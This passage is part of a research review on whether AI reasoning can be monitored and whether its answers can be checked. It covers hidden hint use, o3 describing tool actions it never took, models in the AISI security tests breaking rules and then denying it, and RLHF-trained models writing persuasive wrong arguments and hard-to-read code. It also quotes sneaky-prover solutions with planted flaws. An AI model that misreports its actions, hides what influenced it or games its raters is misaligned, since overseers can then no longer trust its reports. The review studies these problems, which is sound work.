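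| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59%, 63% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

Written reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions but fewer than 10% of the grade-school science questions, where the answers were mostly determined before the model wrote anything. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so a gain in accuracy is not a reliable measure of how much the answers depend on the reasoning.

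Lanham and colleagues also tested for the hidden codes that Roger and Branwen had predicted, citing Branwen's argument about short answers as a reason to look. They had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, which should destroy any information carried by commas or word choice, and accuracy stayed almost the same. Replacing the reasoning with a long row of dots didn't improve accuracy over answering directly, so the extra computing time didn't explain the benefit of reasoning either. Both results come from a 2023 model with short chains of thought, so they don't show what much longer RL training would produce.

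Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. A model that can already solve a problem internally has little need for the steps it writes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Similarly, when models added between 2 and 16 numbers, the written reasoning affected the answer less for easier sums and for larger models.

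These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is only part of faithfulness. Reasoning might describe the model's method correctly even if the model didn't need it to reach the answer, and reasoning that the model did need might leave something out. In a prompt like Turpin's, the bias could slant the chain of thought, which could then determine the answer. Cutting the chain of thought short would change the answer, so the reasoning would look faithful even though it never mentioned the bias.

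The experiments don't show that RLHF caused the problem, though it plausibly contributes. Korbak and colleagues point out that when an ordinary chatbot is prompted to reason, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of its output. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a purely pretrained model would follow its own text more closely than one trained with RLHF, because it is trained to continue text plausibly, but they didn't run that comparison.

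### Hints and outcome-based RL

Outcome-based RL might make a model's chain of thought more faithful to how it reached its answer, because it removes the direct pressure to please a reader. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. If the hint moved a model to that option, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. They found that faithfulness rose early in RL and then levelled off, and that the finished models did not always say what they had based their answers on.

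*Lie to Me* (2026) applies the test to newer reasoning models and finds that disclosure rates vary widely with the type of hint. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the judge, models most often disclosed the two types of hint that involved breaking rules, at 77.7% and 79.4%. They least often disclosed hints that applied social pressure, at 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with the user, and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B disclosed only 16.7% of consistency hints.

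The choice of judge mattered almost as much. A separate automatic pipeline scored disclosure of sycophancy hints at 97.3%, while Sonnet scored it at 53.9%. A chain of thought may mention the user's opinion without identifying it as the reason for the answer, and judges can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as disclosure. A single disclosure rate for "reasoning models" therefore means little without the type of hint and the scoring rule.

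These tests used models that had finished training, while *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tracks the problem during training, using arithmetic questions with hints that are correct 75% of the time. A model can score about 75% by copying the hints without learning any arithmetic. Under ordinary outcome-based RL, the model followed wrong hints more and more often as training went on, but seldom mentioned them in its chain of thought. Overall accuracy stayed near the 75% ceiling, so it was impossible to tell from the score alone how the model was getting its answers.

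The formula for KL-penalised RL in the previous section similarly predicts that training favours use of the hint but doesn't change how often correct outputs that use it also mention it. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts follow a hint that is always right, that a fifth of those attempts mention it, and that the remaining 80% of attempts succeed one time in ten. At first, 16% of outputs use the hint without mentioning it, and 28% (20% + 8%) are correct. If training continues until nearly every output is correct, the share that use the hint without mentioning it rises to 16/28, or 57%. A fifth of the outputs that use the hint still mention it, but unfaithful answers are more than three times as common as before training.

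### When monitorability rises during RL

The improvement that Chen and colleagues observed early in RL seems to be a benefit developers get without aiming for it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated when it happens. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. They rewarded only correct answers and format.

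Their main measure uses a second model that reads the chain of thought and judges whether a hint, or some other change to the prompt, affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the second model flags, multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it doesn't flag. A model that flags 80% of affected answers and leaves 75% of unaffected answers unflagged scores 0.60, while one that flags every answer scores zero.

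| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, consistent with the pattern in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint of the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. There were also some losses that don't show up in the averages. Training Qwen3-4B on science made its reasoning slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

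Instruction-following data improved monitorability even when it came last. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, another 600 steps on instruction-following data brought Qwen3-4B to a peak score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for training without it. Better problem-solving did not explain the gains, since accuracy and monitorability rose together on some tasks and moved in opposite directions on others. Training on hard problems, which the model rarely solved, gave an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Allowing longer responses during training lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29 but slightly improved accuracy.

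It is less certain that the higher scores reflect greater faithfulness. Xiong and colleagues found that as monitorability rose, the model's outputs became more predictable, its reasoning and answer both attended more to the prompt, and its answer attended less to the reasoning. Attention is how a transformer draws on earlier tokens, so one would expect roughly the opposite if the model had begun to depend more on its written steps. A model that keeps referring to the prompt will tend to mention a hint in it, regardless of what produced the answer. Xiong and colleagues warned of a false sense of monitorability.

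In a different kind of test, they changed the conclusion of the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, the checkpoints that did well on one measure mostly did well on the other, which supports the more hopeful reading. The agreement was less consistent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both models had already learned to write long chains of thought before the experiment began, so the early rise in this RL run is not evidence about what happens when RL is applied directly to a base model.

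### False reports of what the model did

A model can also misreport its actions, which people can often check against software logs of the programs and tools it used. In 2025 Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 described actions it had not taken while working on tasks. *OpenAI's o3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, speculates that training may have rewarded successful tool use and sometimes credited invented use too. It also suggests that the newer RL in general leaves results intact but makes models worse at explaining themselves. The article supports neither idea with a controlled experiment.

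Halstead and Westover describe the incentive more exactly. It applies when a scorer sees the final answer but not the chain of thought. Suppose a user asks a model to find prime factors by trying each candidate in turn, and the model takes a shortcut. It can admit this or claim to have followed the instructions. The scorer can't tell whether the claim is true, so, all else being equal, it will prefer the answer that makes it.

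If the shortcut gave a wrong answer, admitting to it would probably soften the penalty, so a model has an incentive to misreport its method only when the proper method would have produced the same answer. Halstead and Westover tested this by adding a comment to the problem saying that the number was prime, which meant the shortcut would give the right answer. With the comment, o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, misreported its reasoning more often.

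Models also give poor accounts of what influenced them when the influence is in their own chain of thought. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, which reliably changed the answers, and then asked the models to explain those answers. The models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning, and almost never did when it was extreme and clearly at odds with how the model should behave. They mentioned plausible insertions more often, though most models still omitted them more than half the time. As in the addition example, a model asked why it gave an answer offers a plausible reason, which may not be the real one.

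*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers tests in which models search a simulated computer system for a hidden string, under rules about what they may attack. Each of the five models did 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five sometimes broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that was not the target.

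When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently admit it, and they called the action wrong less than half the time. The chain of thought often contained no reasoning about the violation. One cause was that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases, a model wrote that an action might be cheating and then went ahead.

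Not all of these are confabulations. As AISI acknowledged, a model that correctly reports its action but calls it allowed may have misunderstood the rules. Denying the action is a false report whether or not the model understood them. AISI also found that more capable models did not cheat more often, and inferred that the details of training affect cheating more than ability does. Its tests did not compare training methods, so they can't show which details matter.

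### Why training favours a confident guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains plausible falsehoods as a statistical effect of training. The paper covers false statements about the world, but much of its argument also applies to statements that models make about themselves.

They begin with a base model trained on nothing but true statements. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random errors, and use the model to mark them: if it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, count that as "valid". Call the share of wrong verdicts m. Then the rate at which the model writes errors satisfies

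error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how far the model misjudges the total probability of the statements it marks as valid. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

To prove the bound, suppose the model wrongly accepts k errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them at least k/|E| of the time. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share q of the training text. The total probability it gives to everything it rejects is within δ of q. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest must be errors. The overall error rate is therefore at least k/|E| + q − |V|/|E| − δ. Each half of the quiz counts for half the marks, so m is half of k/|E| + q, and substituting 2m for that sum gives the bound.

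Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Nobody can recognise a stranger's birthday as correct without having seen it, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share that never appear.

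A model's own internal method is an extreme case of such a fact. The training text was written before the model was trained, so it doesn't describe how the model adds 36 and 59. It does contain thousands of human accounts of addition, so the model can always produce a plausible guess. This reasoning goes beyond what Kalai and colleagues proved, but it agrees with Anthropic's explanation of why the model says it carried the one.

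Later training teaches the model, to some extent, to answer "I don't know". Anthropic found features in Claude that lead it to decline questions by default, and other features that switch this off when a name is familiar. When the researchers artificially activated the second group, the model answered that Michael Batkin, a person it had no information about, played chess. The same error can happen without intervention if a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person.

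Scoring often works against such training. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, while the tenth gives only partial credit for saying "I don't know".

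They propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of −1 if it answers and should abstain.

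OpenAI's figures show that newer reasoning models can guess more. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, quotes hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The three models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of RL. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and similar methods have reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, so training after pretraining can either increase or reduce them.

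### What a best-of-N scorer can see

Best-of-N selection can only choose among explanations the model already gives, so its effect on faithfulness depends on what the scorer can observe.

Among correct answers, a scorer that checks only whether the answer is right selects faithful and unfaithful explanations in the same proportions as the model writes them. It still raises the share of selected answers that use a hint without saying so, for the same reason RL does. In the earlier example, as N grows, this share approaches the same 57%.

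A scorer that judges the whole reply but can't see how the model produced it is in the position that Halstead and Westover describe. Suppose a model falsely claims to have checked its work in 2% of replies and makes no such claim in the rest, and the scorer rates replies with the claim higher. The chance that at least one of 16 samples contains the claim is 1 − 0.98^16, so selecting the top-rated sample raises the rate of false claims from 2% to about 28%. Selection can also make honest admissions of ignorance less common. If the model admits ignorance in 90% of replies and guesses in the rest, a scorer that rates any plausible guess above an admission of ignorance will select a guess from 16 samples 81% of the time.

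A scorer can use the logs to reject a reply that claims a test the model never ran, and the chain of thought to reject an explanation that contradicts that reasoning. Neither source would expose the model's false claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying, because the only record of how it did the addition is in its activations.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

Many of the failures so far involve questions the model could answer without writing out any reasoning, or hints it could easily follow. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's propensity to think out loud and the necessity of doing so. When a task is so hard that the model must write out its steps to solve it, an explanation invented afterwards can't replace those steps.

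*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies found unfaithful reasoning because the model had already computed the answer and could use the text to rationalise it. When the researchers set tasks that models could not do without written reasoning, the text almost always showed what the model was doing. If the most harmful things a model might do also need long reasoning, a model's failure to mention a hint it used on a quiz question is a poor guide to the danger. Korbak and colleagues think such reasoning is likely to be necessary for many severe risks, but not all.

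Xiong and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since harder test questions produced lower monitorability, but the two findings are compatible. A hard question may need a long chain of thought to solve, but copying a hint takes no work, and a model that can't solve the question has more reason to copy. Monitorability depends on whether the model needs to write down the particular thing the reader wants to know about.

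Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested that distinction. They used difficult tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's records. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without reasoning, so the answer can't have been ready beforehand. They then removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis.

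Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time with a detail in the prompt and 30% of the time without it. The detail then influenced at least 10 of every 40 correct answers, or 25%. If only 2% of the correct answers mention that influence, the reasoning omits it in most of the cases where it should appear. In the actual experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and one clinical attribute at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never acknowledged either. The team found such failures in four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families.

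Bürger and colleagues assume that a detail with a measurable systematic effect is one of the key factors, and they exclude details that change the success rate by 8 percentage points or less. No explanation lists everything, and a small shift in probability may not deserve a sentence, but a doctor reviewing the diagnosis would probably want to know about a detail with a larger effect than that.

Their explanation is that reasoning can be necessary for one part of a task and not for another. A model may need to write out unit conversions for a set of laboratory values but take the patient's age into account while computing a single token. They think Emmons, Jenner and colleagues probably tested a stricter case, in which the behaviour being studied itself took many consecutive steps. They expect the written reasoning to reveal such behaviour unless training has made the text illegible or taught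 the model to control what it writes.

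## Answers that become harder for people to check, 2024 to 2026

A chain of thought can help a model even if nobody reads it, but someone usually has to decide whether to accept a worked solution or a program. In 2024, one team of researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, and another rewarded models for answers that people would probably approve. Both teams found that people became worse at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

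### What a reward for correct answers did to solutions

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI started from a GPT-4-family model lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. They then trained it with RL on grade-school word problems, using a program that checked only the final answer, and applied a small KL penalty throughout.

The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer because it began solving each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible but still ended in the correct answer. At about 8,000 training steps, they reached the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

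Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, but this training made the contractors slower and less accurate. OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

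Some of those errors may have been reasonable judgements. The grading program used the final answer, but contractors were told to judge the solution. A contractor who rejected a right answer because the working was garbled would probably have been marked wrong. Such a rejection is still a failure of legibility, but it is less dangerous than accepting a wrong answer.

### A game between a prover and a small verifier

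To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a 2021 idea called the prover-verifier game. The prover is the model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores them. The aim is to satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are always right, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

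The verifier has to meet both conditions, because it could achieve completeness alone by accepting every solution, or soundness alone by rejecting every one. Real networks can only approximate either condition. Soundness is harder to train for because nobody can list every persuasive mistake in advance, so the game makes the prover look for them. For each problem, the prover receives a randomly chosen instruction to be either "helpful", writing a correct and convincing solution, or "sneaky", writing a wrong but convincing one. The sneaky instruction presents the flaw as a study aid and warns against making it obvious.

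Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Collect solutions to half of the training problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They come from the starting prover and, in later rounds, from the provers of earlier rounds as well.
2. Train a fresh copy of the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. Train a fresh copy of the prover with RL on the other half of the problems, using the new verifier's scores.
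4. Add the new prover's solutions to the collection and start again.

The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, provided that the solution fits its role:

R = s·v if v > 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

Here v is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The sign s is +1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. A helpful prover gets a reward of 1.5 for a right solution with v = 1.5, −0.5 for a wrong one with v = 0.5, and −1 for a right one with v = −0.5. An unconvincing right solution can earn less than a mildly convincing wrong one, which pushes the prover from the start to write solutions that convince the verifier.

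The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one early example, it wrote that 45 + 90 is 110 and that 150 − 110 is 33. In a later one, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution sets the problem up correctly but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concludes that the flatmates need four gallons instead of three, and that each pays $100 instead of $75. Once such solutions enter the collection, the next verifier learns to reject them, and the sneaky prover has to find a different kind of mistake.

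Kirchner and colleagues proved that the two conditions hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. If a wrong solution could fool the verifier, a sneaky prover would gain by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, and training real networks is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

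The reward that worked best also departs from the theory, which requires every solution that fits its role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. A reward that followed this rule did worse. Under that reward, helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a tiny model could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style and so had little need to detect errors. With the best-performing reward, the styles were easy to distinguish at the end of the first round but almost impossible to tell apart in the last.

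### How small the verifier can be

The method worked only within a range of verifier sizes. Training went similarly with verifiers pretrained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute.

With a verifier at one ten-thousandth scale, training was unstable and the provers were weak and hard to read. In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The problem asked for the father's age, which is 45. The solution opened with several sentences promising to define "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then calculated in dollars and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check the mathematics, in which case training rewards the prover for whatever style the verifier happens to score highly.

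When the verifier was as large as the provers, they became good at mathematics, but their solutions were again hard to read and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They couldn't rule out that better training settings would have helped at both extremes of verifier size.

### Testing the verifier and the readers

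To test whether the verifiers had improved, the team trained new provers solely to fool them. After the first round, a verifier one-hundredth the prover's size resisted all of these attacks for at least 8,000 RL steps. With a verifier one-thousandth the prover's size, some attacks kept succeeding until round four.

They also ran a best-of-N test, in which they gave the verifier N solutions to each problem, exactly half of them correct, and recorded how often its top choice was correct. A verifier choosing at random would score 50% at any N. Ordinary best-of-N accuracy would have been misleading, because a better prover gives the verifier more correct solutions to choose from.

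Larger values of N make the test harder, because the verifier fails if even one wrong solution gets the top score. If 1 in 100 wrong solutions outscores every right one, that alone makes the verifier choose wrongly 1% of the time at N = 2, when it scores one wrong solution, but 63% of the time at N = 200, when it scores 100. In the experiment, scores on the balanced test rose over the rounds. Each verifier judged solutions from the helpful prover of its own round, so the rise could reflect a better verifier, solutions that were easier to check, or both.

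The human results surprised the researchers most, because the reward had never included a human judgement. Over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved far more problems.

The evidence that people also found sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which 10 contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this ordering, fatigue or practice may have affected the results. In the main study, each person worked for at most four hours. GPT-4's grades for short portions of the sneaky solutions are also consistent with the solutions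 becoming harder to judge. The average portion became more valid while the worst stayed very poor, as one would expect if each solution were sound except for one hidden flaw.

### The legibility tax

Training with the prover-verifier game produced legible solutions but, according to OpenAI, achieved only half of the improvement in accuracy that came from training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the final accuracies at 60% for the game and 80% for the correctness-only model, a "legibility tax" of 20 percentage points.

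The true loss of accuracy from training for legibility may be smaller than the study measured. A fairer comparison would have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, but Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The game also required the model to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader. However, the study used only one fairly easy set of problems, with standard solutions and known answers, so it is unknown how large the loss would be in research mathematics, where there are no known answers to check against.

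### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried the two-model arrangement that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and then froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. In its ordinary role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and produce a solution that the verifier would accept. In its sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer, and it was given the correct one so that it could avoid it. The solver and translator started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.

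When the solver is wrong, keeping its answer means defending a mistake, so the reward changes sign. A translation then loses more reward the further its score is above average.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lost about one problem in 1,024, so by this measure the tax almost disappeared. The 22.3% probably makes the difference look larger than it is, because the prover in the ordinary game had to write its checkable solution without separate reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

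There is less evidence that the translations are legible. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second of two rounds than in the first, and the ordinary translations became shorter and better structured, but no people judged the translations.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the solver's answer, and 99.8% of translations did. The translator can produce a new argument for that answer, so even a valid translation may not show how the solver reached it.

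### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

Roytburg and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off in 12 open models already trained to reason. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning about competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. They measured transfer utility, which is how much a partial piece of reasoning helps a small model reach the right answer. The table shows eight of the models.

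| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility (rank correlation −0.39), and Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weak ones. The table supports only a milder claim, because the two GPT-OSS models fit the pattern but Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are nearly as accurate and rank first and third in transfer utility. Transfer utility correlates more strongly with reasoning length (+0.68), presumably because longer reasoning leaves out fewer steps. The models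 also differ in size, data and training method, and the study has no before-and-after comparison, so it can't show that RL made their reasoning harder to follow.

Researchers tested how well a small model could identify wrong mathematical solutions. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. The small model scored 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning when the researchers had planted the errors, but only 0.47 on mistakes GPT-OSS-120B had made itself. On other models' own mistakes, it scored 0.63 for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1. The natural mistakes came from problems that most of the models failed, and different models failed different ones, so difficulty may explain part of the gap, but tests with planted errors can still make a model's work look easier to check than it is.

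Preference training by itself seems unlikely to improve transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues scored the reasoning with two open reward models of the kind RLHF uses and a third that grades individual steps. Among correct answers, the scores barely correlated with transfer utility.

### Rewarding approval instead of correctness

A reward for correctness leaves a model free to write solutions that nobody can follow. A reward for human approval discourages that, since people seldom approve of gibberish, but it introduces a different problem. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that people accept, and f the share of wrong answers that people accept. The approval rate is then

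A = c·a + (1 − c)·f.

Training for correctness raises c, the share of answers that are correct, without targeting a and f, the approval rates for correct and wrong answers. Training for approval can raise any of the three, including f, by making wrong answers more persuasive. If c is 0.5, a is 0.7 and f is 0.4, the overall approval rate is 55%. Raising f to 0.65 increases it to 67.5%. To achieve the same increase through accuracy alone, the model would have to raise c from 0.5 to about 0.92. Raising f increases approval most on hard tasks, where c is low and wrong answers are common. The prover-verifier game, by contrast, deliberately trains a sneaky prover to raise f so that the next verifier can learn to lower it.

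Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured these quantities with human judges. In one task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, from the APPS dataset, a model wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem.

For question answering, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on the general preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that human judges checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave the model a reward of 1 if its program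 passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule agreed with a human judge's verdict almost as well as another human did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between humans).

The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and the students could run the programs on their own tests. RL barely changed the share of correct outputs, but it greatly affected the judges.

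| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People were wrong more than half the time about the answers of the model with the task-specific reward, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since judges used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after RL, and spent slightly longer on programs from the RL-trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RL).

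The arguments and the code became misleading in different ways. Before RL, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves, for example by supporting answer A at first and B by the end. After RL, they were consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. One argument about academic publishing supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of dollar figures, and a judge cited those figures as the reason for agreeing. These arguments were easy to read, but people were less able to spot the errors in them.

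The code also became harder to read. Incorrect programs had more complicated branching and loops, and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time. In one case, the starting model put its main logic in a short function called "check", where judges could easily find the error. The RL-trained model solved the same problem with nested loops and conditions. This program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting model's passed 58.3%, but it passed every test written by the judges, who had relied on those tests because they couldn't follow the logic.

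Wen and colleagues also ran the comparison with a reward for correctness. Accuracy improved, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training for approval. On programming, where the reward now required passing every test, judges became more confident and better calibrated. On the reading questions, they often chose "unsure" because the reward had not improved the explanations. Like the OpenAI result, this shows that rewarding only the answer doesn't maintain the explanation. But it also shows that such a reward doesn't always make work harder to judge, at least in a small model after a modest amount of training.

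### A dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments. During RL, the program cut each passage to 482 tokens. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimated that this left too little information to answer about 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passage. The model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have identified it, so training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded.

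They repeated the training with the general reward model, and at first the reward rose while accuracy fell, as in the original study. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two settings.

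In a reply printed with the critique, the original team said they had left out the passage deliberately, to imitate hurried people, who can't check a long article for every answer. They also pointed out that RL software commonly cuts long inputs. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper mentioned neither choice, even though it described its method as standard.

The critique considerably weakens the reading results as a measure of ordinary RLHF. They still illustrate the extreme case in the approval formula, where f can rise but c hardly can. That case may still occur in practice whenever a model's work is too hard for its raters to check.

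The programming results are more reliable, but the readability finding may have another explanation. The program cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each solution to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code whether or not it fooled anyone. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on judges.

### Checking code and proofs in 2026

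Later work confirms that people struggle to spot errors in machine-written code, regardless of how training affected it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines stating what must be true at a given point in a program. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49%, but were similarly confident in both cases.

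In the notation above, a is 0.74 and f is 0.51. If 90% of a model's assertions were correct, programmers this accurate would reject about a quarter of the correct ones, and about 7% of the assertions they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% before checking. The experiment didn't compare models before and after RL, so it measures the difficulty of the task, not the effect of training. But it shows how often a reward based on such judgements could reinforce persuasive mistakes.

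A checker can also mistake an unfamiliar argument in a proof for an error. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares proofs by Anthropic's Opus with the human ones in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid. An AI judge classed 371 of the model's proofs as taking a different approach from the human proof and flagged 29 as errors. Two mathematically trained authors reviewed every flagged proof and found that three were correct. The judge had flagged those three only because they left out a case about cubes, which Heath's proof covers but the proposition doesn't require.

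In research mathematics, a person or a model can write a formal proof in a language that a small, trusted program checks line by line, so people don't need to follow the proof to verify it. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) covers the results in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, which have public formal proofs. It found no confirmed substantive error in the principal results, although human reviewers have not independently reconstructed every informal proof. A formal proof establishes only the statement as encoded, so people still have to check that each encoded statement matches the intended theorem.

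## Chains of thought that stop reading as ordinary language, 2025 to 2026

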